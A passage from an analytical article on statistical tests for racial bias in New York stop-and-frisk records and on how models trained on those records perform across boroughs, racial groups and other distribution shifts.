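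Goel and colleagues acknowledge that they may have overestimated the number of weak stops because officers may have had information that wasn't in the model's data. Suppose the model gives 1,000 stops a 0.8% chance each. If officers had an unrecorded tip in 100 of them, the true chances could be 6.2% for those and 0.2% for the rest, so the model would wrongly count those 100 as weak. The model could also undercount weak stops. Another 1,000 stops with an estimated chance of 3% could include 600 at 0.5% and 400 at 6.75%, and none of the 600 would be counted as weak. The 43% figure could therefore be too high or too low. Goel and colleagues reply that officers must be able to state their reasons and that the department designed the form to record them, but this is less reassuring if officers tick boxes out of habit.

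### The racial gap before and after adjustment

The white–Black gap in hit rates for weapon stops shrinks as the comparison becomes more specific:

| Comparison, weapon stops in 2011–2012 | White | Black | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All stops | 11% | 2.5% | 4.5 |
| Average within the same precinct and type of location | – | – | 2.0 |
| Same recorded circumstances as the stops of Black people | 3.8% | 2.5% | 1.5 |

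The hit rate for Hispanic people was 3.6%. For the last row, Goel and colleagues took 178,742 stops of Black people, changed the recorded race to white, kept everything else the same and reran the model. The result adjusts not only for place but also for the time, the person's age and build, and the reasons on the form.

The share of the gap that place explains depends on how the gap is measured. In percentage points, the full adjustment cuts the gap from 8.5 to 1.3, a reduction of 85%. If the gap is measured by the logarithm of the ratio, so that each halving of the ratio counts equally, location alone removes a little over half of it and the full adjustment removes nearly three quarters.

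Goel and colleagues trace the disparity to two practices. Officers applied a lower threshold for stopping people of any race in high-crime areas, especially in public housing. They also applied a lower threshold to Black and Hispanic people than to similar white people in the same area. The racial gap that remained after accounting for location appeared in nearly every area, so a few unusual precincts can't explain it. Goel and colleagues couldn't tell whether officers knowingly accepted weaker evidence or overestimated how many Black people carried weapons.

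For stops in public housing, changing the location in the model raised the predicted hit rate more than changing the person's race did. Officers stopped 42,941 Black people there on suspicion of carrying a weapon, with a hit rate of 1%. When Goel and colleagues changed the race to white in the model, the predicted rate rose to 1.3%. When they instead moved the stops to the street in the same precinct and left race unchanged, it rose to 2%. The second calculation needs more caution, because it suggests a lower threshold in public housing only if people stopped there and on the street were alike in ways the form doesn't record. If fewer people in public housing carried weapons, the hit rate could be lower there even if officers used the same threshold.

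### Why other studies reached different conclusions

Three other analyses of the same programme used different years and made different comparisons:

- Gelman, Fagan and Kiss (2007), in *An Analysis of the New York City Police Department's “Stop-and-Frisk” Policy*, compared the number of stops of each group with its arrests in the previous year.
- Ridgeway (2007), in *Analysis of Racial Disparities in the New York Police Department's Stop, Question …*, a report by the research organisation RAND at the department's request, used several benchmarks for stops and also compared what officers found.
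- Coviello and Persico (2013), in *An Economic Analysis of Black-White Disparities in NYPD's Stop and Frisk Program*, compared the share of stops that ended in arrest.

| Study | Years of stops | What it compares | Citywide | After adjusting for place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gelman and colleagues | 1998–1999 | Stops per earlier arrest, Black relative to white | 1.23 times, all crimes | 2.5 times for violent crimes, 1.8 for weapons |
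| Ridgeway | 2006 | Frisks or searches that found contraband, white and Black | 6.4% and 3.3% | 3.8% and 3.3%, also adjusted for other circumstances |
| Coviello and Persico | 2003–2011 | Arrests per stop, Black minus white | −0.34 points | +0.39 points |
| Goel and colleagues | 2011–2012 | Weapon stops that found a weapon, white relative to Black | 4.5 times | 2.0 times |

Adjusting for place widened the gap for Gelman and colleagues. They treated earlier arrests as a rough measure of how much crime each group committed and modelled the number of stops y of ethnic group e in precinct p as:

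y_ep ~ Poisson( (15/12) · n_ep · exp(μ + α_e + β_p + ε_ep) )

Here n_ep is the group's arrests in that precinct the year before, and 15/12 scales them to the 15 months of stop data. The term μ sets the overall rate, β_p lets each precinct have more or fewer stops per arrest, and ε_ep allows for extra random variation. The group term α_e shows whether officers stopped some groups more than those groups' arrests would predict in the same precinct. Citywide, Hispanic people had 1.39 times as many stops per arrest as white people. After adjusting for precinct, the ratio was 1.9 for violent crimes and 1.6 for weapons.

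In the fitted model for violent crimes, officers made about 0.43 stops per earlier arrest in precincts where less than 10% of residents were Black, but 0.21 where more than 40% were. The gap is wider within precincts because citywide totals combined many Black arrests from precincts with few stops per arrest and many white arrests from precincts with more, which concealed part of it. The citywide figure isn't fully comparable with the larger ratios, however, because it covers all crimes and they cover two categories. For property and drug crimes, officers stopped white people about as often as Black people, or slightly more often, relative to arrests.

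Ridgeway repeated one version of this model, again adjusting for precinct, with stops from 2006 and arrests from 2005, and the gap almost vanished. Officers stopped Black people 1% less often than their share of arrests would predict and Hispanic people 6% more often. For violent crimes, each group's stops were within 2% of its benchmark. Since both analyses adjusted for precinct, place can't explain why they disagree. Policing may have changed in the eight years between them, or arrests may have changed as a benchmark. Ridgeway warned that the benchmark may hide bias because the same police force makes both the stops and the arrests. If officers arrest too many Black people one year and stop too many the next, the biases can cancel out.

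The choice of benchmark mattered more than the adjustment for place. Officers stopped Black people 50% more often than their share of precinct residents would predict, but 20% to 30% less often than their share of suspects in crime reports would predict. The residential benchmark doesn't account for differences in crime rates among residents, and the suspect benchmark doesn't account for how much time suspects spend where police can see them. Ridgeway considered conclusions from any of these benchmarks questionable.

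Ridgeway compared the results of frisks and searches after adjusting for place, time, suspected crime and other circumstances. The adjustment lowered the rate at which officers found contraband on white people from 6.4% to 3.8%, close to the 3.3% rate for Black people. Officers found weapons in seven of every 1,000 frisks of Black people and eight of every 1,000 frisks of white people in similar circumstances, a difference that was not statistically significant. Goel and colleagues found a larger gap, but they looked only at stops for suspected weapon possession and included those without a frisk.

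Coviello and Persico found that Black people were 0.34 percentage points less likely than white people to be arrested after a stop citywide, but 0.39 points more likely after adjusting for precinct. They made this adjustment by giving each precinct its own baseline arrest rate, which economists call a fixed effect. Without it, Simpson's paradox could produce a citywide gap even if officers in every precinct treated both groups alike. Coviello and Persico concluded that officers were not biased against Black people, because stops of white people were slightly less likely to lead to an arrest after the adjustment.

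This conclusion is fragile. The 0.39-point difference had a standard error of 0.20, so it was barely distinguishable from zero. When Coviello and Persico also controlled for the type of crime, it fell to 0.23 points and was no longer significant. After adjusting for precinct, stops of Black people were also about 1.8 points less likely to end in a summons, which by the same reasoning would suggest bias against Black people. Taking both outcomes together, officers look biased against Black people if they value an arrest at less than about four and a half summonses. Coviello and Persico thought a ratio of four or more was plausible, but they had no direct evidence of what officers valued.

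Their result also didn't hold for the stops that officers were legally required to record, such as those involving a frisk or an arrest. They set this finding aside because an officer deciding whether to stop someone can't know which kind of stop it will become. That is a good reason not to apply the test to those stops alone, but it doesn't show that officers recorded stops fairly when recording was optional.

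Goel and colleagues also adjusted for precinct, so their disagreement with Coviello and Persico must come mainly from other differences. Goel's team studied only weapon stops and counted weapons found instead of arrests. In the version published in the *Journal of Legal Studies*, Coviello and Persico (2015) kept their conclusion about stops but reported "suggestive evidence" of bias in the decision to frisk.

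### When the choice of place is part of the problem

A comparison within precincts takes the number of officers in each precinct as given. If commanders sent more officers to a neighbourhood because of its residents' race, Black people could be stopped far more often even if officers in each precinct treated everyone alike. Place would then mediate the effect of race on being stopped, and adjusting for it would remove part of the discrimination an analyst wanted to measure.

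Ridgeway gives an example of how strongly deployment affects the totals. One precinct has 100 officers and 1,000 residents, 90% of them nonwhite. Another has 20 officers and 1,000 residents, 30% of them nonwhite. If each officer stops the same number of residents at random, 80% of the people stopped will be nonwhite, compared with 60% of residents across the two precincts. The figures can't show whether the department had a good reason to send five times as many officers to the first precinct.

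Goel and colleagues found that the map of weapon stops closely matched the map of homicides from 2006 to 2011, which fits the usual reply that police go where the crime is. The match supports sending more patrols to those areas, but it doesn't justify stopping people there on less evidence. In some public housing, hit rates were so low that Goel and colleagues doubted the stops met the legal minimum. Lawsuits also uncovered training materials that told officers to question people in public housing without reasonable suspicion of trespass.

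Coviello and Persico took the objection seriously and tried to say what biased deployment would look like. They found more stops per resident in precincts with larger Black populations, with a correlation of 0.39. They then imagined a police chief who divides a fixed number of officers between precincts to minimise crime, giving the crime rate C_i in precinct i a weight β_i. With p_i officers in precinct i, the best division satisfies:

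β_i · C_i′(p_i) = β_j · C_j′(p_j)

Here C_i′ is the change in crime from adding one more officer. Unequal weights would suggest that the chief cares more about crime in some precincts than in others. But estimating the weights would require knowing how crime would change under a different deployment, and the records only show crime levels under the actual one. It is also unclear whom a higher weight would favour, since residents would get both more protection from crime and more stops. Coviello and Persico therefore left the question open. Deployment between precincts could be fair or unfair even if the comparison within them is fair.

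### Why unequal hit rates don't prove unequal thresholds

A threshold is the lowest chance of finding a weapon at which an officer will act. The hit rate is an average over everyone above the threshold, including people far above it. Two groups can therefore have different hit rates even when officers apply the same threshold to both, which researchers call the problem of infra-marginality.

*Fast Threshold Tests for Detecting Discrimination* (Pierson, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) gives an example in which hit rates differ by race even though officers apply the same search threshold to everyone. White pedestrians have either a 1% or a 75% chance of carrying a weapon, Black pedestrians have either a 1% or a 50% chance, and officers can tell the types apart. Officers search anyone with at least a 10% chance, so they search only the higher-risk type. If there are 100 higher-risk people in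 each group, officers will find 75 weapons on the white pedestrians and 50 on the Black pedestrians. The lower hit rate for Black pedestrians looks like discrimination.

The opposite mistake is also possible. Suppose 50 white pedestrians each have a 20% chance of carrying a weapon and 100 each have a 50% chance, while 50 Black pedestrians each have a 20% chance and 50 each have an 80% chance. Officers search white people only if the chance is above 30%, but search Black people if it is above 10%. They search 100 people in each group and find 50 weapons in each. The hit rates are equal even though officers search Black people who have a 20% chance of carrying a weapon and don't search white people with the same chance.

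Coviello and Persico's method avoids this problem by assuming that people respond to the police. If officers search one type of person more, fewer people of that type will carry contraband, until everyone whom officers might search is equally likely to have it. The average likelihood then equals the threshold for a search. Gaebler and Goel (2024), in *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination*, note that other researchers have criticised this assumption as contrary to the evidence. The assumption is also hard to reconcile with the New York records, in which the estimated chance of finding a weapon varied widely from stop to stop.

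The problem also affects Goel and colleagues' comparison. The hit rate was 3.8% for similar white people and 2.5% for Black people, which suggests that police stopped Black people on less evidence, but a few white people with very obvious weapons could produce the same gap.

### The threshold test

The threshold test tries to estimate the thresholds themselves. It assumes that an officer sees each person's chance P of carrying a weapon and acts whenever P is above a threshold t, which can differ by race and precinct. For each group in each precinct:

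share acted on = Pr(P > t)

hit rate = E[P | P > t]

The second expression is the average chance among people above the threshold. The test fits thresholds and distributions of risk that together reproduce both observed rates. An analyst doesn't need to know what the officer noticed about each person, because the distribution of P already includes it.

Pierson and colleagues describe these distributions with two numbers for each group in each precinct. One is the share φ of people who carry a weapon. The other, δ, measures how different armed people look from unarmed people. Each person gives off a signal x, which follows a normal distribution with mean 0 for unarmed people and mean δ for armed people, and a standard deviation of 1 for both. The officer's estimate is then:

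P = 1 / (1 + ((1 − φ)/φ) · exp(−δx + δ²/2))

For example, suppose φ is 2%, δ is 2, and officers stop everyone with a signal above 2. They will stop about 3.2% of people, and about 31% of those will have a weapon. But a person exactly at the cutoff has only a 13% chance of carrying one, so the hit rate is more than twice the threshold.

For about 723,000 New York weapon stops from 2008 to 2012, the test estimated thresholds of roughly 6% for white people, 2% for Hispanic people and 1% for Black people. The records leave out people whom officers chose not to stop, so Pierson and colleagues used census data to represent the people officers might have encountered. Halving or doubling the assumed share of white people in each precinct hardly changed the thresholds, largely because it didn't change the hit rates. Within the same precincts, the thresholds for frisking someone after a stop were also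 lower for Black and Hispanic people than for white people. That pattern persisted when Pierson and colleagues split the data by year, time of day, age and sex.

The test still needs assumptions about place. For each group in each precinct, there are two observed rates but three unknowns: φ, δ and t. To estimate them, the model builds φ and δ from one effect for race and another for precinct, which assumes that racial differences in carrying weapons follow the same pattern everywhere. If they don't, the model could mistake a local difference in risk for a difference in thresholds. Gaebler and Goel, one of whom helped to develop the test, write that the data alone do not identify its estimates.

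The earlier predictions are also hard to reconcile with a strict threshold. Goel and colleagues estimated that 19% of white people in weapon stops had less than a 1% chance of carrying a weapon, which shouldn't happen if officers consistently required about a 6% chance. Thresholds may have varied a great deal between precincts, officers or stops. Pierson and colleagues simulated data with noisy thresholds to check how such variation would affect the frisk results. The estimates fell as the noise increased, but the racial gap remained, so the direction of the gap is easier to trust than its exact size.

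### Combining two simple comparisons

Gaebler and Goel propose a test that needs only each group's search rate and hit rate (the share of searches that find contraband), with no estimate of the threshold. If one group has a higher search rate and a lower hit rate, the test indicates that officers applied a lower threshold to that group. If the group with the higher search rate also has the higher hit rate, the test is inconclusive.

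The test depends on a condition called the monotone likelihood ratio property. The proportion of one group at each level of risk, divided by the same proportion for the other group, must consistently rise or consistently fall as risk increases. One group is then riskier than the other throughout the range, and neither is overrepresented at both extremes.

Suppose this condition holds and officers apply the same or a higher threshold to Black people. If Black people are the lower-risk group, a smaller share of them will be above the threshold, so officers can't search them more often. If they are the higher-risk group, the average risk of those above the threshold will be at least as high, so their hit rate can't be lower. So if the condition holds and the records show that officers search Black people more often but with a lower hit rate, the threshold for Black people must be lower.

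The test's conclusion can be wrong when officers can judge risk much more easily in one group than in the other. In an example about bank loans, Gaebler and Goel apply the same 50% threshold to two groups. Lenders approve 50% of the first group, of whom 62% repay, and 38% of the second, of whom 67% repay. The test would indicate discrimination against the second group, although the only difference is that its members' risks are more spread out. Gaebler and Goel checked estimated risks in lending, education and criminal justice, including police stops, and found that the test's condition held approximately. Because they estimated these risks from recorded features and observed outcomes, hidden differences could remain.

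They applied the test to searches in 2.8 million stops by 56 California police agencies in 2022. It indicated discrimination against Black people in 33 agencies and against Hispanic people in 32, and was inconclusive for nearly all the others. Hit rates alone would have suggested that about a third of the agencies discriminated against white people compared with Black people.

Ridgeway's figures for New York also suggest a lower threshold for frisking Black people. In 2006, officers frisked 45% of the Black people they stopped and 29% of the white people, and found weapons on white people more often. After he adjusted for place and other circumstances, the frisk rates were 46% for Black people and 42% for similar white people, and contraband was still slightly less common among Black people. Both conditions for a lower threshold still hold, but the differences are small, and the difference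 in weapons was not statistically significant. The test shows only which group faces the lower threshold, not by how much, so it is compatible with Ridgeway's view that circumstances explained most of the gap in frisk rates.

### Comparing daylight with darkness

After dark, officers find it harder to see a person's race before making a stop. Researchers use this in the "veil of darkness" test, which compares stops at times of day that are light in one season and dark in another. If race affects whom officers stop, the racial makeup of the people stopped should differ between light and dark. The test assumes that the people on the street at those times are much the same whether it is light or dark.

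Yuan and Ye (2026), in *The Cross-Context Threshold Test*, found a problem with combining the veil-of-darkness comparison with the threshold test. They selected 146,491 New York weapon stops from 2008 to 2012, all made during hours that are light at some times of year and dark at others. When they ran the standard threshold test separately on the daylight and darkness stops, it estimated very different risk distributions for the same racial groups. The veil-of-darkness comparison assumes that the people are the same in both conditions, but the model could fit a change in stops as a change in the people.

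Their new test makes each group in a precinct have the same risk distribution in both conditions. It also requires the threshold in darkness to be no higher than in daylight:

t_dark = t_day − decay, where decay ≥ 0

The new test again found higher thresholds for white people in the New York stops, and it flagged some precincts that the standard test had missed. Yuan and Ye also simulated stops in 50 precincts where they knew the true thresholds. The new test detected more of the biased precincts and wrongly flagged none, but its threshold estimates were less accurate than the standard test's. Yuan and Ye attribute the standard test's smaller errors to overfitting, which is an odd explanation because overfitting would normally increase errors measured against the true values. The simulated data also followed the new test's assumptions, which should have given it an advantage.

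Those assumptions may not hold in real stops. Yuan and Ye argue that lower thresholds in darkness also make the thresholds of different groups more alike, but this doesn't follow. If the threshold fell from 6% to 5% for white people and from 5% to 1% for Black people, both would be lower, but the gap would grow from one percentage point to four.

The shared risk distribution is a larger problem. In the threshold test, risk means the chance that someone is carrying a weapon, given what the officer can see. Darkness hides bulges and objects as well as faces, so officers would find it harder to tell armed people from unarmed ones. The distribution of their estimates could therefore change at dusk even if the same people were on the street carrying the same weapons.

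## Do models trained on stop records do worse in another borough or racial group?

A model trained on New York's weapon stops was far less precise for Black pedestrians than for white ones, and in the Bronx than in Manhattan. Training only on stops of Black pedestrians, or only on stops in the Bronx, didn't raise precision for that group or borough, so a failure to transfer probably isn't the main cause. Weapons were also rarer in stops of Black people, which could explain most of the racial gap. Studies of income, health and traffic data have found larger losses when a model trained in one place is used in another, often because of something missing from the data.

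### The stop-and-frisk test

Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2021) tested this while assembling *WILDS*, a benchmark of datasets for comparing methods of coping with distribution shift. They started from Goel and colleagues' version of the stop records and kept weapon stops from 2009 to 2012 that had complete forms and involved Black, white or Hispanic people. They report 506,283 such stops, of which 3.5% found a weapon. Their training, validation and test sets add up to 592,319, so at least one of these counts is wrong.

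The model was a logistic regression with 29 features that an officer could observe before the stop. Koh and colleagues removed the local hit rate, and they also removed race because using it might be illegal. They added an indicator for each of 75 precincts for the comparison between racial groups, but not for the comparison between boroughs, since a weight learned for a Bronx precinct is useless in Queens.

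Koh and colleagues trained all the models on stops from 2009 and 2010 and tested them on stops from 2011 and 2012. For each model, they set the threshold so that it recovered 60% of all the weapons in the test data, then calculated precision separately for each group. They chose this measure because stops with a very low chance of finding a weapon may violate the Fourth Amendment.

They trained one model on 155,929 stops of Black pedestrians and another on a random sample of the same size from everyone. A second pair used 69,129 stops, either all from the Bronx or from the whole city. (The captions to their results swap the two sizes, and the figures here follow the text.)

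| Group tested | Precision, trained on everyone | Precision, trained on one group | Group used for training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 13.5% | 13.1% | Black pedestrians |
| Hispanic | 18.3% | 17.4% | Black pedestrians |
| White | 36.2% | 36.0% | Black pedestrians |
| Bronx | 7.5% | 7.4% | Bronx |
| Brooklyn | 16.2% | 15.8% | Bronx |
| Manhattan | 22.4% | 20.7% | Bronx |
| Queens | 16.8% | 15.7% | Bronx |
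| Staten Island | 10.7% | 10.5% | Bronx |

### Telling the explanations apart

A gap like the one between Black and white pedestrians could arise in several ways, and each predicts a different result from training on the group itself:

- The model may have failed to transfer. If "furtive movements" meant something different in stops of Black people, weights fitted to everyone would suit those stops badly. A model trained only on Black pedestrians should then do better.
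- The model may have had too few examples from the group. Replacing other stops with more of the group's own should help in this case too.
- The features may carry less information about who is armed in that group, or weapons may simply be rarer there. More of the group's own stops would then make little difference.

Koh and colleagues kept the total number of training stops the same within each pair, so a smaller training set couldn't cancel out any benefit. Precision for Black pedestrians fell by 0.4 percentage points when the model was trained only on their stops, and precision in the Bronx fell by 0.1. Both results favour the last explanation. Either a failed transfer or a shortage of examples would have led to an improvement, so the test can't separate the two, but neither seems to matter much here.

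This was to be expected for Black pedestrians, who made up about 64% of the training stops, because the random sample would already have included roughly 100,000 of them. The Bronx is a stricter test, because a random sample of 69,129 stops would have included only about 20,000 from there. Training on the Bronx alone more than tripled the number of local examples but did not help.

Analysts often measure how well a model transfers by comparing its score in the new place with its score at home. By that method, the Bronx model improved by 13 points in Manhattan, from 7.4% to 20.7%, but weapons are harder to find in the Bronx whichever model is used. Comparing two models in the same borough avoids this problem. The citywide model, whose training data included some Manhattan stops, scored 22.4% in Manhattan, 1.7 points higher than the Bronx model.

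Koh and colleagues therefore recommend keeping the test data fixed and changing only the training data. Their example is a model that finds heads of wheat in photographs of fields. It may score lower in a test region where the plants grow more densely, even if training on other regions did it no harm. In that dataset, training on other regions did lower accuracy. A model trained that way reached 49.6%, compared with 63.3% for one whose training data included the test regions. Models trained on the stop records showed no comparable gap.

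This is why Koh and colleagues left stop-and-frisk out of the ten datasets in their benchmark. They wanted datasets in which the shift itself made models worse, so that a better training method could improve their performance. They didn't try group DRO, a training method that concentrates on whichever group the model handles worst. They reasoned that it was unlikely to help if training only on that group did not. Separately, they said they opposed stop-and-frisk and any version of it guided by machine learning.

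### Lower precision where weapons are rarer

Koh and colleagues concluded that predictions for some groups are "intrinsically noisier", perhaps because of biased policing, and that more features might be needed. Their precision figures don't establish this, because precision also depends on how common weapons are. If π is a group's hit rate, R is the model's recall and F is the share of unarmed people it wrongly flags, then:

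precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F)

Suppose a model catches 60% of armed people and wrongly flags 10% of unarmed people, among both Black and white people. Goel and colleagues found hit rates of 2.5% for Black people and 11% for white people in the same two test years. At those rates, the model's precision would be 13% for Black people and 43% for white people. This difference is larger than the one Koh and colleagues observed, even though the hypothetical model separates armed from unarmed people equally well in both groups.

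With Goel and colleagues' hit rates, a flag from the WILDS model multiplied the odds of a weapon by about 6 for Black people and about 4.6 for white people, so it was at least as informative for Black people. But a single citywide threshold probably flagged a larger share of white people, including many less obvious cases, so the difference doesn't show that the model ranked Black people more accurately. Recall for each group, or the chance that the model ranks an armed person above an unarmed one, would show whether it did, but Koh and colleagues reported only precision.

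The gap can do harm even if base rates explain it. If police used the model to choose whom to stop, about 86% of the Black people it flagged would be unarmed, compared with 64% of the white people. The low hit rate may itself result from policing, since officers who stop people on weaker evidence find fewer weapons. Collecting more training data of the same kind would fix neither problem.

### What the test would miss

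Training a model on one borough can't reveal a hidden variable that varies within that borough. Suppose the two invented places from earlier, A and B, were both in the Bronx. A model trained only on the Bronx would still average over both places. A citywide model could make the same mistake, and then comparing the two models would show no difference. The city's real hit rates varied greatly within boroughs, especially between public housing and public transit.

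The test measures only how well the models ranked stops. Koh and colleagues trained them as though armed and unarmed people were equally common, which makes the raw predicted probabilities far too high. They used the outcomes of the test stops to choose each threshold. A police department would have to choose its threshold before knowing those outcomes, so it could flag far too many or too few people if hit rates had changed.

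Moving from the Bronx to Manhattan is also a fairly mild change, because officers in both work for the same department and fill in the same form. The boroughs still differ in ways a model can use. Srivastava and colleagues got better results in their Manhattan-to-Brooklyn experiment when they included location. The WILDS test had no model trained only on Manhattan, so the full drop in performance from using the Bronx model there could be larger than 1.7 points. Koh and colleagues give no margins of error for these scores, and the smallest differences may be due to chance.

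### How often does the relationship itself change?

When a model does worse in a new place, either the mix of cases has changed or the chance of the label given the features, P(y|x), has changed. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, built a set of tests called WhyShift to separate the two. They used a method from *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023), which compares the model's errors in both places on a shared mix of cases. If p(x) and q(x) are the frequencies of a type of case in the old and new places, the shared mix gives it a weight proportional to:

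p(x)q(x) / (p(x) + q(x))

For example, suppose a model's error rate in one borough is 10% for stops that began with a radio call and 20% for other stops. In a second borough, the rates are 15% and 30%. Radio calls account for 80% of stops in the first borough and 40% in the second, so the overall error rate doubles from 12% to 24%. On the shared mix, which is 64% radio calls, the error rate would be 13.6% in the first borough and 20.4% in the second. This 6.8-point difference comes from a change in P(y|x), and the other 5.2 points of the increase come from the different mix of stops.

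The split helps an analyst choose a remedy. If the mix of cases has changed, it may be enough to give more weight to the training cases that resemble the new ones. If P(y|x) has changed, the analyst needs to add a missing feature or get labelled data from the new place.

Liu and colleagues found 169 pairs of places or periods between which accuracy fell by more than eight points. They attribute most of these falls mainly to changes in P(y|x), though they give the share as 80% in their introduction and 87% in their results. For example, a model of long taxi rides lost 16 points between New York and Bogotá, all because of a change in P(y|x). The 80% and 87% figures cover only large falls, and the causes of smaller ones may differ.

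Liu and colleagues trained a model on Californians to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000, and it lost 10.3 points of accuracy in Puerto Rico. The largest changes were among college-educated people in fields such as business and education. They suspected that language affected earnings in those jobs, so they added a census measure of English proficiency, which cut the loss to 2.1 points. The same measure made no significant difference when they applied the model to South Dakota, so recording a hidden variable may help in one place but not in another.

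Moving a model between demographic groups hurt its performance much less in their data. In five datasets, including COMPAS, a model trained on the largest group by sex and race did nearly as well on the smallest group as a model trained on that smallest group. The stop records seem to show a similar pattern. Training only on Black pedestrians lowered precision for white pedestrians by just 0.2 points, while training only on the Bronx lowered it by more than a point in Manhattan and Queens. However, the model in the racial comparison also had precinct indicators to help it.

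### Why another benchmark seems to disagree

Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2023) tested 19 methods on 15 prediction tasks in areas such as health, education and finance in *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*. Models that were more accurate on familiar data were usually more accurate on new data, with a correlation of 0.81. Liu and colleagues found that this correlation was much weaker when the relationship between the inputs and the outcome, P(y|x), changed. Accuracy on familiar data explained 84% of the variation in accuracy on new data when they changed only the age mix of Californians, but 19% when they moved the models to Puerto Rico and 4% when they moved traffic accident models from California to Oregon.

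The two results probably conflict because the studies measured different things. Gardner and colleagues pooled all 15 tasks. An easy task tends to be easy in both the familiar and the new setting, so pooling produces a correlation even if accuracy in the familiar setting is little help in choosing a model for a given task. Liu and colleagues compared models on one move between settings at a time, which is the relevant comparison for someone deciding which stop-and-frisk model to take to another borough.

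Gardner and colleagues also suggested, as an exploratory finding, that covariate shift might explain what remained of the gaps after accounting for accuracy on familiar data and changes in how common the label was. They based this on a correlation of 0.99 between changes in the features and changes in the models' predictions. But a fixed model's predictions depend only on the features, so they would change with the features whether or not P(y|x) had also changed. The result therefore doesn't contradict WhyShift.

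Gardner and colleagues found that accuracy fell by 4.5 points when a model for predicting diabetes was applied across racial groups, and by 1.3 to 2.6 points when models for three other tasks were applied across regions, the reverse of the order in WhyShift. However, they compared each model's score on new data with its score on familiar data, so a group that is harder to predict looks like a failed transfer. The size of the gap also had a correlation of about 0.7 with the change in how common the label was. At least part of the diabetes gap could therefore have the same kind of cause as the low precision for Black pedestrians in New York.

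Special training methods didn't solve the problem in either benchmark. In TableShift, methods designed for robustness narrowed the gap between familiar and unfamiliar data mostly by doing worse on familiar data. In WhyShift, fairness methods and methods for unbalanced data did about as well as the standard model they modified.

Liu and colleagues had more success when they added only 250 labelled cases from the new place, especially when they chose cases from the part of the population where P(y|x) had changed most. This would be harder with weapon stops, because at a hit rate of 3%, 250 stops would include only seven or eight weapons.

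### Do causal features transfer better?

One proposed remedy is to use only features that cause the outcome, on the theory that causes work the same way everywhere. Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, tested this on 16 tasks, 14 of them from TableShift. They used published research to decide which features were causes. In the diabetes task, for example, education and past smoking counted as causes, while high blood pressure counted as an effect. Models trained on all the features were more accurate on every task than models trained only on causes, and they lost less accuracy when moved to a new setting. Adding effects of the outcome to the causal features also improved accuracy in new settings.

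That last result matters for stop records because the most useful features, such as a bulge, are effects of carrying a weapon. A strictly causal model would have to discard "suspicious bulge" and "suspicious object", which Goel and colleagues used in their simple rule. It would keep features such as age, and would probably find far fewer weapons in any borough.

*A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* (Machlanski, Riley and colleagues, 2025) argues that the experiment wasn't a proper test of the theory. Many of the features Nastl and Hardt labelled as causal, such as place of birth and race in the income task, had some of the least stable relationships with the outcome. Machlanski and colleagues infer that Nastl and Hardt either misclassified these features or had no data on a confounder. Many non-causal features were stable, so it made sense for a model to use them.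 Nastl and Hardt had anticipated part of this objection. They accepted that confounding was possible, checked that misclassifying any single feature wouldn't change their findings, and argued that the theory's assumptions rarely hold in data like these.

Machlanski and colleagues also ran a simulation in which the causal model performed best once the relationship between the other features and the outcome reversed. This result supports causal models less than it appears to, because the equation that generates the outcome directly includes those supposedly non-causal features. The simulation does show that features with an unstable relationship to the outcome are dangerous to rely on, whether or not they are causal.

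Reddy and colleagues proved that when the distribution of a hidden confounder changes, the best predictions require relationships specific to each setting as well as those that hold everywhere. Goel and colleagues' model included such relationships by letting the weight of each ticked box on the stop form vary by precinct, but it can't learn them for a precinct with no past stops.

Causal knowledge may be more useful when the shift is large and a few labelled cases are available from the new setting. Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026), in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, studied an analyst who has M candidate models, each based on features whose relationship with the outcome might carry over, and n labelled cases with which to choose between them. For linear regression, they proved that the analyst can reliably benefit from the best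 candidate only if its error is lower than the others' by at least about:

log(M) / n

Large shifts tend to produce differences of this size. When shifts are small, the candidates perform too similarly to tell apart with a few cases, and using the causal knowledge may work no better than ignoring it. Performance drops only modestly between New York's boroughs, which suggests that causal knowledge would help little there.

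A mild shift is also a poor test of any method for removing spurious correlations. In *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, Salaudeen, Chiou and Koyejo (2024) argue that a dataset is suitable for testing these methods only if the spurious correlation reverses in the new setting or becomes much weaker relative to the noise. When a model trained in the Bronx keeps most of its precision in Manhattan, there is little evidence of such a reversal. A method that failed to improve on that model might still work well where the correlations do reverse or become much weaker.

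### Newer models for tabular data

Since these benchmarks appeared, developers have introduced tabular foundation models, which learn from a large collection of tables and can then make predictions for a new table without further training. The best known is TabPFN. *Empirical Evaluation Of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) points out that developers designed such models assuming that training and test cases come from the same distribution. Training on other tables can't supply a variable missing from the new one, so there is no obvious reason why these models would avoid the problem of hidden confounders.

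Results from three American states suggest that a model's accuracy falls only slightly when it is used in a new place. In *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026), TabPFN averaged 79.6% accuracy when its training and test data came from the same state, but only 66.8% for its worst group. When the data came from different states, those averages fell to 78.2% and 64.2%. Most of the gap between groups was therefore already present when the model was tested in the state it was trained on, much as in the stop records.

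Results for individual moves vary widely around the averages. In Massachusetts, a model trained on Arizona data was 78.0% accurate, compared with 83.0% for one trained locally, and its accuracy for the worst-off group was 61.6% instead of 77.0%. But in Michigan, the model trained on Massachusetts data did better than the local one. An adapted version of TabPFN raised the worst-off group's accuracy after a move by about four points on average, but lowered it by more than five points for the move from Massachusetts to Michigan.

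Some shifts badly damage a model's accuracy and others barely affect it, so it would help to know in advance which kind a model faces. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) tests methods for detecting harmful shifts in TabPFN and a similar model, using 14 datasets in which the effect on accuracy ranges from catastrophic to benign. None of the 14 contains police stops. A warning system for stop records could miss a harmful shift if officers in a new borough ticked the same boxes equally often but for different reasons. The forms would look unchanged, and only the outcomes of stops could show that the model had stopped working.

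## Can a model be trained to withstand changes in a variable nobody recorded?

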